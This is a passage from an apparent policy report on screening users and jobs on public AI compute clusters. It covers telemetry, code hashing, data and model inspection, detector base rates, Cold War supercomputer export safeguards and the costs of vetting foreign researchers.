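The true figure was 4.2 × 10^19, a little under half of that. Telemetry can narrow the gap by showing how hard the GPUs were working. The ordinary "GPU utilisation" reading isn't ideal for this because it measures the share of time the GPU was doing any work, and a GPU can be busy all day at a tenth of its top speed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers how chips could help verify what people use them for, suggests more detailed performance counters as a source of FLOP counts.

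Memory readings also give a rough idea of the model's size. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes before the program loads any data. Ordinary fine-tuning needs several times as much memory, because the GPU must also store the planned changes to the weights.

Staff would have to add up all the jobs in a long run, most simply by totalling all the training in a project. That total would still leave out the original training of any published model the project started from.

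These estimates would be good enough to enforce a rule about very large runs, but even with an exact FLOP count for the colleague's job, staff would learn only that it was small.

### Whether the content is dangerous

Telemetry shows little about the content of training data because the amount of computation hardly depends on what the tokens mean. The program turns each token into a list of numbers, and the GPU multiplies those numbers by the model's weights. If the biologist and her colleague fine-tune the same model on the same number of tokens in batches of the same size, their jobs will have almost identical power use, memory use and network traffic.

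Telemetry can still contain hints about the subject. One of the networks in the MIT challenge, SchNet, was designed for molecules, so a job that matches it is probably chemistry. But most large models for text, proteins and DNA have fairly similar designs, and knowing that a job is probably biology is only weak evidence that it is dangerous. It is also much easier to learn that a project is about biology from its title and abstract.

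Nobody could train a classifier to detect hazardous runs in the usual way either. Step 3 needs labelled examples, so someone would have to train many dangerous models and record the telemetry. Even then, the classifier would work only if hazardous runs differed from harmless ones in something the sensors measure.

Gargiulo and Kulp mention that researchers have reconstructed users' text from a record of which parts of a language model had been active. Some physical traces of a computation therefore reveal content, and finer measurements might reveal more than the readings in these experiments. But a centre that recovered its users' data this way would invade their privacy as much as if it had opened the files, with far more effort and worse results.

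Rahman and Tajdari consider it an advantage that their method never accesses the data, weights or training settings. Users could accept this kind of monitoring without worrying that staff were reading their unpublished work. But without that access, the method cannot distinguish a vaccine project from a weapons project.

### Inspecting the code, data and finished model

Someone has to look at content to judge it, but software can begin examining the code without showing it to anyone. In *SIREN*, Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that they tried on LUMI with 12 volunteers, who ran 13,448 jobs. They wanted to identify programs more reliably than by name, because a Python program often appears in the records only as Python.

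SIREN calculates a fuzzy hash of each user's program or Python script. An ordinary hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes completely if a single character changes. A fuzzy hash is built from chunks of the file, so similar files get similar codes. Software can compare two of these codes and score their similarity from 0 (unrelated) to 100 (practically identical). Staff can therefore discover that an unknown program is a slightly altered version of a known one without reading either.

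This would be useful against a program that a centre has banned, such as a cryptocurrency miner, but it could be misleading about the colleague. If he borrows the biologist's training script and changes only the name of the data folder, the two scripts will score close to 100, and his job will look like more of her approved work.

A person who read the script would learn more, including which published model the user started from and where the data was, and that might be enough to prompt a question. But scripts also contain unpublished methods, and sometimes passwords that users should have kept elsewhere, so researchers may reasonably object to strangers reading them.

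Staff can examine the training data before the run produces anything. For DNA and protein sequences, software could do much of this checking by comparing them with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens, as some companies already do before they manufacture DNA for a customer. A match wouldn't prove bad intent, because vaccine researchers use such sequences too. Text is harder to judge, because a collection of virology papers could be used to train a good teaching tool or a dangerous assistant, and the difference may lie in a few hundred documents among many thousands.

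Reading data is also the most intrusive option for many projects. Even files with no confidential records may hold three years of results that a rival group would want. The search could also create a new danger, since a central record of who has data on which pathogens would be valuable to a thief. A centre should probably keep only the outcome of each search and delete any copies it doesn't need for an investigation.

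Testing the finished model is the most direct way to tell whether a training run was hazardous. For a fine-tuned language model, staff could give the same test to the original model and the new one. If the original fails most questions about a dangerous technique and the new version passes them, the fine-tuning has added a worrying capability. This comparison is easier to interpret than the new model's score alone, because published models can already answer many biology questions. It is less helpful for a protein model, which proposes sequences rather than answering questions. A specialist may need laboratory work to find out whether those sequences do anything.

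The centre would need to hold back the weights for hours or days while staff ran the test. Testing may also expose private information to staff, such as hospital notes, because models sometimes repeat passages from their training data.

Some methods can make inspection less intrusive. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that trusted processors issue "receipts" recording which data a job processed and how. Software could then check a claim about the job, such as that a model was trained only on an approved dataset, without revealing the data to anyone. If software can't settle the matter, an inspector could view the material in a controlled room under the user's supervision and take away only what they remember.

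If someone had approved the biologist's protein data in advance and the colleague then trained on something else, a receipt would reveal the switch. It wouldn't show that the approved data was safe, so a specialist would still have to check it once. Public clusters would also need new hardware to issue these receipts, whereas a supervised viewing requires only a room, an expert and a cooperative user.

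### Ten hazardous jobs in a million

Inspection takes so much skilled time that a centre could only do it for a small number of jobs. Suppose, then, that it has a detector to choose them. The cluster runs 1,000,000 jobs, of which 10 are hazardous, and the detector catches 99% of the hazardous jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. This is much better than telemetry alone could do, so the detector would presumably scan some of the data as well. The results would be:

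- hazardous jobs flagged: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10;
- harmless jobs flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000.

Here one job in 100,000 is hazardous, so a detector that is 99% accurate flags about a thousand harmless jobs for every hazardous one. People tend to assume that an alert from such a detector is 99% likely to be right. This mistake is known as the base-rate fallacy because it ignores the base rate, which is how common hazardous jobs are to begin with.

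At its recent pace, DeltaAI would take about eight months to run a million jobs, so its staff would get about 43 alerts a day. If each took an hour to investigate, the work would occupy five or six people full time. They would usually go more than three weeks without a real case, and might well stop looking carefully long before one arrived.

For half the alerts to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless job in 100,000, or 0.001%. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a false-positive rate of 3.06% on the much easier task of telling whether a GPU is training a model at all. It isn't designed to find hazardous jobs and would be a poor substitute for a detector that was. If 300,000 of the million jobs were training models, it would correctly flag about 297,000 of them as training and wrongly flag about 21,000 others.

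The centre can get better results by checking only the jobs that are most likely to be hazardous. The next table shows the same detector applied to different groups of jobs. The size of each group and the number of hazardous jobs in it are invented, but they follow from the reasonable assumptions that most hazardous runs are small and that most involve biology.

| Jobs checked | Number of jobs | Hazardous jobs among them | Hazardous jobs flagged | False alarms | Hazardous jobs never checked |
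|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Large jobs only | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 9 |
| Jobs from biology projects | 50,000 | 8 | 8 | 500 | 2 |
| AI training in biology projects | 10,000 | 8 | 8 | 100 | 2 |

Checking only large jobs cuts the false alarms to 100 but misses nine of the ten hazardous runs. Checking AI training in biology projects also produces 100 false alarms but finds eight of the ten, so about one alert in 13 is real. Over eight months, staff would get an alert roughly every two days, which a part-time specialist could handle.

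Recognising training jobs would help most by narrowing the search for hazardous ones. The application shows which projects are about biology, and telemetry shows which of their jobs are training a model, so the detector has to search only those jobs. Finding the two hazardous jobs outside biology, which might be training models for cyberattacks, would require a separate search of computer security projects.

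A second check can also remove many false alarms. If a specialist reviewed the flagged jobs with the same error rates as the detector, the 10,000 false alarms would fall to about 100, and nearly all of the hazardous jobs would still be on the list. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A second classifier using the same telemetry would probably be wrong about many of the same jobs, whereas someone who reads the data has new information.

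Many of the false alarms would come from the same few projects, because researchers run similar jobs again and again. Staff could investigate a project once and then set aside further alerts about it for a while. But they should look again if the data changes. Otherwise, after investigating a biologist's work in March, they would set aside alerts about her colleague's work on different data in April.

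The example assumes a base rate of hazardous jobs, which is the hardest number to find out. Peisert noted in 2010 that security staff seldom know the base rate, and nobody knows how many hazardous jobs run on public clusters. If there are none, every alert is false. A centre could at least test its detector by running a few harmless jobs with specially marked data and counting how many its staff find.

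## Supercomputer safeguards in the 1980s and 1990s

The closest precedent for vetting users and inspecting their jobs on AI clusters comes from the Cold War. From the mid-1980s, the US government worried that other countries would use American supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and missiles. It tried to keep certain people from using supercomputers in the United States and attached conditions to those that companies sold abroad.

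### Soviet-bloc scientists on American campuses

In early 1985, NSF announced that it would spend $200 million on supercomputer centres at four universities. Two of those centres still exist, and one of them, NCSA in Illinois, now runs DeltaAI.

The draft contracts required the universities to deny access to researchers from the Soviet bloc, China and other countries under export controls. Sanger (1985), in *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers*, reports that Cornell, Princeton and Illinois refused. NSF offered a milder clause, under which each centre would follow whatever policy the government eventually adopted. Illinois and Cornell also objected to this clause, and NSF dropped it from their contracts, according to Physics Today.

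Stephen Bryen, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, argued that it made no sense to refuse to sell supercomputers to the Soviet Union and then let its scientists use them in the United States. He told Sanger that if the government allowed this, it would have "lost the whole export-control battle in one swoop". Forty years later, Moolenaar made much the same complaint in his letter about ACCESS.

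The government also had a diplomatic reason to act. The State Department's declassified memo *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985) explains that Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers, had agreed to sell them only to buyers who would keep out nationals of the restricted countries. Japan had already refused about three dozen visas for this reason. The United States had no such rule, and scientists from those countries had used supercomputers there for hundreds of hours.

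Officials considered three options for machines at universities and companies:

- no access for people from the restricted countries, which the government would enforce through visas;
- no access, with exceptions that the government would decide case by case;
- "indirect access", in which staff at each centre would screen these users' programs and monitor what they ran.

Indirect access was an early version of workload oversight. According to the State Department memo, it would let harmless research continue and give the centres more information about their users' work. It would also create a complicated bureaucracy, make misuse easier than under a ban, and leave enforcement to centre managers, who would probably dislike it. But the memo suggests that foreign scientists would be unlikely to attempt military work if they thought someone was watching, so even imperfect monitoring might have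 deterred them.

Nobody knew how many people a ban would affect. According to Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers*, John Connolly, who ran NSF's supercomputing office, checked the names of 700 principal investigators and found two Czech citizens. He called this "at most" a 1% problem, and two in 700 is about 0.3%. But he had checked only the principal investigators, and the students and visitors on their projects may have done much of the computing.

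NSF's director, Erich Bloch, proposed relying on ordinary management instead. The centres would give every user a password, send NSF lists of users for the intelligence agencies to see, and report each person's use of the machine to the PI. Bloch thought outsiders would find it hard to get in, and he was more concerned about abuse by authorised users. He expected a PI to notice if a team member used more time than the results justified.

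Public clusters still work largely this way. Bloch's argument was stronger in 1985, when computing time was so scarce that researchers guarded every hour. Today the biologist's colleague needs only 30 GPU-hours, which could easily be mistaken for a failed experiment.

In a statement that November, the American Physical Society, which represents physicists, accepted that the government could classify information but called restrictions on unclassified university machines an "unprecedented intrusion into institutional academic freedom". Connolly mentioned that some academics feared particle accelerators and biotechnology centres would be restricted next.

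### What Directive 189 protected

President Reagan approved National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985. The directive, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The White House (1985) said in a public statement that these results were to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the government would normally have to classify the information.

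The directive was a victory for universities, and today's export rules exclude fundamental research on similar grounds. But it covered information, not equipment, so a government could leave published papers unrestricted and still decide who could log in to a supercomputer. Officials were still debating access that December.

In February 1986, the Los Angeles Times editorial *Big Brother Wins Another* said that the government had "apparently won" the argument over access. It argued that the restrictions were pointless because peer reviewers would watch how researchers used the machines, and Soviet scientists could buy time on private ones. The editorial is weak evidence of what the centres then did, but its point about private machines was good. NSF's lawyers had already noticed that foreign researchers could probably buy time from companies such as Boeing.

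### Conditions on exported machines

The government could demand much more from foreign buyers, because a company needed an export licence to sell them a supercomputer. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) lists 36 possible conditions. Officials chose from this list for each licence, so few buyers would have faced all of them.

The conditions barred nationals of seven countries, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea, from having passwords, and barred anyone else from running work on their behalf. They also required the manufacturer's representatives to be stationed at the site to maintain the computer and guide the buyer's security staff.

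At a university under the strictest conditions, a new project would have gone through these steps:

1. A peer review group, with experts from each department that used the machine, considers the project and sets limits on the computing it should need. Security staff and a technical committee then approve it.
2. The user writes and tests a program in "development mode", where staff can inspect it.
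3. Security staff and the manufacturer's representatives certify that the finished program matches the approved purpose.
4. The program runs in "production mode", in which the user can't change it without new approval.
5. The computer records a statistical profile of each production run. Staff read the usage logs every day, take random samples of data, and can stop a job to examine its output.
6. An independent consultant audits the site every three months, and US officials or the manufacturer can inspect its programs, data and logs at least once a year.

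Current AI clusters have nothing this thorough. Even so, certifying the program wouldn't necessarily stop the biologist's colleague, because he could run her certified training program on different data. The random samples might expose him if the examiner understood biology. Another condition required outside data to pass through a separate computer where staff could examine it first, which would have given them a second chance to catch him.

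The bureau, which later became the Bureau of Industry and Security, eventually wrote a shorter standard plan. Its *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* requires the buyer to promise not to use the machine for nuclear explosives, certain missiles, or factories for chemical or biological weapons. The buyer's staff inspect programs "as necessary" and keep logs for two years. Remote users need US permission. The standard plan doesn't require quarterly audits or on-site staff from the manufacturer, although officials could still add conditions for riskier buyers.

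The bureau's sample plan is for a fictional weather forecasting company. As of August 2026, the Export Administration Regulations still required safeguard plans for some exports.

### India's weather computer

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, the machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, compared with more than 150 hours on less powerful machines. US officials worried that India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974, would use it for weapons, or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier.

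After a year of deadlock, the United States and India reached a tentative agreement in December 1986. Its terms were secret, but people close to the talks widely believed that the United States had stopped insisting on American operators and surprise inspections, which India considered infringements of its sovereignty.

India's National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) says it chose a single-processor Cray X-MP in 1988 and dedicated the machine in March 1989. Martin and Raghuram report in *Fray over Cray* (1996) that the United States sold it grudgingly and kept it under direct US security until 1994. The final conditions of sale may therefore have been stricter than the 1986 reports suggested.

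The best evidence that the safeguards worked comes from May 1992, when Indian newspapers complained that engineers could not get time on the weather Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray cited the story as proof that its safeguards worked, according to Auerbach (1993), reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery*.

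This is fairly impressive, since India owned the machine and the engineers were working on Indian defence projects. But the engineers had openly asked for computing time, and it would have been much harder to catch one who disguised a missile calculation as weather research.

A weather centre is also one of the easiest places to notice an unusual program, because it runs much the same forecasting model every day. A university machine shared by all departments is harder to monitor, and India's next purchase was for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, one of the country's leading research institutions.

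Cray built that $10 million machine in about 1990. US officials then spent two years arguing about how to prevent its use for nuclear weapons and missiles, and India gave up on buying it in December 1992. By March 1993, the computer was in Cray's Wisconsin factory, where staff used it to test spare parts. Nobody else wanted to buy it because its technology was 11 years old.

By then India had a supercomputer of its own, the Param, which it could use for nuclear work without asking anyone. The Param combined as many as 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest version was 28 times more powerful than the Cray that India had agreed to buy. It cost $350,000 and had 14 buyers, some of them in Canada, Britain and Germany.

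An official from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the affair a "horror story" for trade and arms control. Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group that opposed the spread of nuclear weapons, thought it vindicated the policy because India had had to build its own machine. The programme they were judging began before the Bangalore dispute. According to UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, India decided on it in 1987, mainly because of the delays over the weather Cray, and gave it about $12 million for three years.

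The safeguards protected the supercomputer in Delhi, but the long negotiations helped persuade India to develop its own without them. That took the Indian government several years and millions of dollars, whereas a user refused access to a public AI cluster can rent GPUs for a small project the same day.

### Country tiers and speed limits

Officials also had to decide which computers were powerful enough to need a licence. They measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1994 the Bureau of Export Administration (1994) raised the definition of a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500. Two years later it stopped using the word in its rules and sorted every country into four tiers:

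| Tier | Examples | Speed above which a sale needed an individual licence in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | No limit |
| 2 | South Korea, Poland, South Africa | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | India, China, Russia | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian users, 2,000 for military or weapons-related ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Varied by country, and officials generally refused |

The safeguards were a form of tiered access based on the buyer's country, the intended use and the machine's speed. They let officials ignore most sales and concentrate on a few, but the speed thresholds soon became outdated.

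The limit for civilian users in Tier 3 rose from 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996 to 12,300 in 1999, according to the Federal Register (1999). In January 2002 it rose from 85,000 to 190,000. The limit had grown 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

The main reason was that ordinary computers kept getting faster. The 1996 rule included a prediction that machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available within two years. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had warned that progress in computing had made fixed thresholds obsolete.

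Buyers could also link cheap computers together, as India did. *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study that strongly influenced the new rules, concluded that the government could not effectively control the export of certain systems. In 2006 the government abandoned MTOPS. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the measure gave too much weight to machines made from cheap, widely available processors, compared with specialised supercomputers.

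Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), were less convinced that foreign availability justified looser limits. GAO's *Export Controls* found little foreign competition, and American manufacturers reported no sales lost to it in Tier 3 countries. Computers above 2,000 MTOPS did not seem to be available there from foreign suppliers without restrictions. India, China and Russia had built their own, but GAO believed these had limited capabilities.

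GAO's findings make it harder to blame the loosening on foreign rivals. American companies dominated the overseas market, so some of the machines that officials considered too widespread to control were American exports. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) also criticized the case for the 190,000 limit for focusing on availability, which doesn't show what a weapons designer could do with a computer, and called for a more thorough analysis.

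### Visits after delivery

The 1996 rules made exporters responsible for screening many of their customers. Critics blamed this change when American computers turned up in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. Congress then passed a law that required companies to notify the government before selling faster machines to Tier 3 countries without a licence. It also required the Commerce Department to check every faster machine exported to those countries from 18 November 1997, whether or not it had needed a licence.

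These checks are called post-shipment verifications. An official visits the site, confirms that the computer is there, and looks for anything inconsistent with the terms of the sale. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* gives the results for the first fiscal year:

| Outcome | Computers |
|---|---|
| Exported and due for a check | 390 |
| Checked, with nothing wrong | 104 |
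| Not yet checked | 286 |

Commerce had therefore completed only 27% of the checks. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining computers were in China, where it could not freely send inspectors. According to GAO, Commerce had not visited any machines exported to China before the two governments reached an arrangement in June 1998, and believed trying would be futile.

All 104 completed checks were favourable, but an unfinished one had found that two computers might have gone to a military user. The favourable results do not show that misuse was rare, because the checks that officials could finish were probably the easy ones. GAO had also pointed out in 1998 that the visits verified where a computer was, but not how its owner used it. A computer used for both engineering and weapons calculations would have passed.

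### The cost of watching

The Bureau of Export Administration estimated that each usage or access log would take about five minutes and each monthly report half an hour. These estimates covered only the paperwork, not round-the-clock supervision, resident representatives from the manufacturer, or the experts who certified programs. A buyer could perhaps justify those costs for a $10 million machine, but they would have been absurd for a desktop computer that had become fast enough to exceed an old limit.

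Delay was the other major problem. Cray lost the Bangalore sale because US officials couldn't agree on which safeguards were enough, although no one had shown that the proposed ones would fail. Raising the limits was an easy way to avoid such arguments, and manufacturers wanted it.

The rules loosened mostly because fast computers became common and profitable to export. Nobody had really shown whether close monitoring worked, since the routine visits of the late 1990s weren't designed to find hidden weapons work on an approved machine.

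### How far the comparison holds

*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a follow-up to the 1995 study, sets out the assumptions behind these controls: some important military problems require a powerful computer, countries of concern have the skills to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make control practical, such as being expensive and hard to move.

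Training the largest AI models fits these assumptions reasonably well, because it needs enormous data centres that few organisations can build. The colleague's project doesn't fit them, because he could run it on a few rented GPUs.

The software is also different. Weapons designers used a fairly small set of specialised programs to simulate explosions or the flow of air around a missile. An expert could recognise such a program from its code, and modern classifiers can sometimes recognise a scientific program from its telemetry. Hazardous fine-tuning, however, uses the same common software as ordinary AI research.

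The Cray in Delhi had one processor and a narrow purpose, whereas DeltaAI has hundreds of GPUs and runs thousands of jobs a day, many from scripts that users have just changed. The export conditions generally prohibited terminals outside the computing facility, but almost everyone on a public cluster works remotely. NSF had already objected at the August 1985 meeting that there were too many remote terminals to secure each one.

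Unlike the officials who negotiated with India, the operator of a public cluster owns the machine, controls the operating system, and doesn't need another government's permission to inspect a job. A university centre could also revive the peer review group from the 1996 list, which compared each project's results with its approved purpose instead of reviewing only the initial application.

Production mode could be useful too, if the centre locked the data as well as the program. For a few biology projects, a specialist would approve the training data once, and software would record a hash of each approved file. Before every later job, the software would check the hashes and block access to any other data. The colleague's new files would need approval before he could train on them, and nobody would have to read the scripts of the thousands of other jobs running that day.

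## What the checks cost legitimate science

Almost everyone who applies for time on a public cluster has an ordinary reason, so any check mostly affects people who pose no danger. They may wait weeks for an account, lose a collaborator or give up. The checks also leave staff less time to help users, and some researchers feel they are under suspicion because of where they were born.

Good figures on how much cluster checks harm legitimate science are hard to find. Better evidence exists on British security checks on foreign researchers and on US investigations of scientists with ties to China. Both affected people more seriously than a delayed ACCESS account would, so they probably show the upper end of the harm cluster checks might do.

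### Waiting for clearance in Britain

The UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) checks foreign students and researchers who want to work on subjects that could contribute to advanced weapons. People from the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United States and six other countries are exempt. Everyone else needs a certificate before applying for a visa or starting the research. UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the results for 2025:

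| Applicants | Approved | Refused | Share of decisions that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23,999 | 997 | 4.0% |
| Researchers | 4,371 | 346 | 7.3% |
| Total | 28,370 | 1,343 | 4.5% |

There were about 21 approvals for every refusal. The figures don't show how many of the refused applicants were a real risk. The ratio also excludes several thousand of the year's roughly 35,000 applications, which were neither approved nor refused. Some of those applicants were probably still waiting, and others may have withdrawn.

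Most applicants get an answer within the target of 30 working days. The Foreign Office received 33,945 applications between January and mid-November 2025, and 670 of them, about 2%, took longer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025), a copy of a minister's written answer.

But a check can meet its target and still disrupt someone's plans. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 13th January 2026* (2026), Wendy Chamberlain, the MP whose constituency includes the University of St Andrews, said that a tenth of the university's ATAS students had had their start dates affected. St Andrews doesn't make a formal offer until ATAS has cleared the student, and the student can't apply for a visa without the offer, so even a short delay in clearance delays both. The minister, Seema Malhotra, replied that some people apply very late.

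Some applicants have waited much longer. Chamberlain knew of delays of up to six months. In late 2022 the Foreign Office had 3,382 open applications, including recent ones, and the oldest had been waiting for 324 days, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office* (2022). The Foreign Office had received over 45,000 applications that year, so the scheme may have coped better in 2025 partly because fewer people applied.

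Universities say they have lost researchers because of delays. Research Professional News' *Russell Group says Academic Technology Approval Scheme backlog risks putting researchers off* reports that the Russell Group, which represents research-intensive universities, complained that people were pulling out of key projects. The group considered computer science among the fields at risk. It had also told Chamberlain that some large companies had left university projects because they couldn't wait any longer. These claims are plausible, but they include no counts and come from universities that want faster decisions.

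Some of the burden comes from poor administration. One of Chamberlain's constituents, a Syrian academic, missed his father's funeral because leaving Britain would have meant restarting his visa and ATAS applications. When her office rang the Foreign Office about his case, the person who answered didn't know what ATAS was. A named contact and a way to speed up urgent cases would have helped him without weakening the check.

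A six-week wait would be a large change for cluster users. ACCESS usually approves its smallest projects by the next business day. The NAIRR pilot's start-up projects last up to three months, so a student who waited six weeks for clearance could miss half the project.

### Staff time at US laboratories

The Department of Energy's experience suggests that a vetting office takes years to build. In 2023 the department set up an office to look for foreign influence in the projects it funds. Its review staff grew from three in May 2023 to 17 in August 2025, serving 14 programme offices, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Actions Could Improve the Department of Energy's Pilot Vetting Process* (2026). The auditors thought this was enough staff, but the office had taken two years to finish its handbook and still had no formal training requirements.

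That office reviews funding awards. For people who use the laboratories, much of the work falls on their hosts, the employees responsible for them. Berkeley Lab requires hosts to take a course, check that each foreign user has finished their training, and explain which changes in immigration status the user must report. The host must also be on site whenever the user is there, or arrange a deputy. Another employee audits the number of people per host every month.

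Even with this effort, records go out of date. Audits in 2002 and 2008 found that some people from sensitive countries had entered laboratories before their background checks were complete. Lobsenz reported that at one laboratory, 14 of the 27 foreign nationals in the auditors' sample no longer needed the access they still had. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Followup on the Department of Energy's Unclassified Foreign Visits and Assignments Program* (2019) found continuing management problems but no sign of unauthorised access at the sites the auditors visited. A centre that vetted people only once would save staff time but would probably end up with the same outdated records.

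### How much research depends on people from abroad

The burden of checking international users depends on who counts as one. EMSL's *User and Proposal Statistics* (2026) covers a Department of Energy research facility in Washington State that serves outside scientists, most of them remotely. In fiscal year 2025, 44 of its 599 users, or 7%, came from foreign institutions. Li, the Chinese citizen who works for a university in Ohio, would not be among the 44. The DOE Office of Science's *Data Archive* has wider statistics, but they are also organised by project and institution, so they don't show users' citizenship either.

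The share of foreign citizens in American research is much larger. About 34,000 people earned doctorates in science and engineering from US universities in 2020. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that 46% of them held temporary visas and 17% were students from China. About 87% of the Chinese graduates stayed in the United States to work. These figures cover all of science and engineering, but AI groups recruit from the same programmes.

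A rule about foreign citizens could therefore affect several times as many people as a rule about foreign institutions. Many of those affected would be the students who write the code and submit the jobs, even on projects with an American PI.

### The investigations of 2018 to 2022

In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. It investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted about two dozen, according to Xie and colleagues. In one prominent case, police arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

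The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, began its own investigations in 2018. By July 2021 these had involved at least 214 scientists, mostly for failing to disclose foreign support, and 90% of the cases concerned China. These figures come from Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, who then measured what happened to scientists who had worked with people in China, most of whom NIH never investigated. They used a method named difference-in-differences:

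1. They found 35,140 US life scientists who had written at least one paper with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014.
2. For comparison, they found 78,086 who had worked with people in other foreign countries but not with anyone in China.
3. They measured how each group's output changed between 2015–2018 and 2019–2021.
4. They subtracted the second group's change from the first group's, which removes anything that affected both groups equally.

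After adjusting for other differences between the groups, the study found that the scientists with Chinese co-authors published 2.1% fewer papers than expected and that their papers received 10.1% fewer citations. In 12 interviews, scientists described losing NIH money, having fewer students and collaborators from China, and avoiding new projects with Chinese institutions.

The pandemic is the main reason for caution in blaming the investigations for the decline, because China's restrictions may have harmed projects with Chinese partners more than other projects. But Jia and colleagues point out that the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money, so the investigations probably caused at least part of it.

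Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, collected online CVs from 129,223 people who had started doctorates between 2008 and 2019, and used software to guess from their names who was ethnically Chinese. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to choose a US doctoral programme, and many went to other English-speaking countries. Publication records showed that ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8–11% less productive.

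This working paper has not been peer reviewed, and names are an imperfect guide to ethnicity. Flynn and colleagues found that formal rules don't explain much of the change. The effects began around 2016, two years before the China Initiative, and extended to people with no professional ties to China. The researchers attribute the effects mainly to a chilling effect, in which people avoid something legal because they fear hostility or suspicion.

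### What researchers feared, and what they did

Xie and colleagues asked researchers directly. Between December 2021 and March 2022 they surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities:

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers;
- 65% were worried about collaborating with China;
- 61% had thought about leaving the United States;
- 45% of those who had received federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more.

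These results probably overstate the problem. People who were upset had more reason to answer, and the survey was conducted for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that formed in response to Chen's arrest. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the likely biases exaggerate the harm, although two comparable surveys had similar results.

Scientists who consider leaving may still stay. Of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025 and ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, according to a study cited in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*. The same article reports that the number of ethnically Chinese scientists returning to China from anywhere abroad rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Much of that rise came before the investigations, as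 China spent more on science and offered better jobs.

A study of established researchers can't measure the loss of students who never came, which may be larger. According to the commentary *Pandora's Box*, NIH director Monica Bertagnolli later acknowledged that government actions had created a difficult climate for Asian colleagues, who might feel "targeted and alienated".

### How far this applies to cluster accounts

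None of these studies measured access to computers. A researcher who has to wait for an account, or even loses one, is in a much better position than Chen was, so it would be wrong to predict that vetting cluster users will cut citations by 10%. Also, Jia and colleagues studied life scientists, many of whom don't need a cluster.

Among the 445 people in Xie and colleagues' survey who meant to avoid federal grants, 84% said they were afraid of legal liability if they made a mistake on a form. That fear applies directly here, because the new ACCESS and NSF rules both require PIs to certify more about their foreign collaborations. An honest PI might decide that a co-author in Shanghai, or even in Toronto, isn't worth the risk. The PI would then not apply, so there would be no record of a refusal.

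Researchers who stop applying for NSF grants out of fear may also lose access to larger computing allocations, because ACCESS allows a PI without a grant only one research project.

ACCESS could measure some of this with its own records by comparing projects that had collaborators abroad before the 2026 rules with similar projects that had none. If the first group then added fewer people or ran fewer jobs, relative to the second, the rules would be a likely cause. This comparison would be cheap and would provide much better evidence than the number of complaints.

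### University rules against citizenship tests

Many academic clusters belong to universities, which have their own rules about discrimination. The University of California forbids citizenship-based restrictions on who may take part in its research, except for classified work at Department of Energy laboratories and certain off-site locations. The policy is long-standing, and a university memo from 1999 is titled "Unacceptable Controls Based on U.S. Citizenship Status".

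The university also manages Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for the department. The laboratory likewise doesn't accept research that comes with nationality restrictions, according to its export-control guidance. But according to the same guidance, NERSC's computers contain the manufacturer Cray's proprietary technology, which foreign nationals can't access without an export licence. The laboratory must also follow the department's order on foreign nationals.

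Berkeley Lab won't take on a project that excludes Li, but it will put her through a review that her American colleagues don't face. Origin matters for employees too. A China-born staff scientist with a green card can't host anyone from a country on the department's sensitive list. Colleagues have to do the hosting instead, which visibly reminds the scientist that the laboratory trusts them less.

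A policy like California's would make it hard for a university cluster not subject to federal conditions to justify a ban on Chinese citizens. It would still allow the cluster to question every team that trains a model on pathogen data, because the teams would not be chosen by citizenship.

### Vetting 10,000 users in different ways

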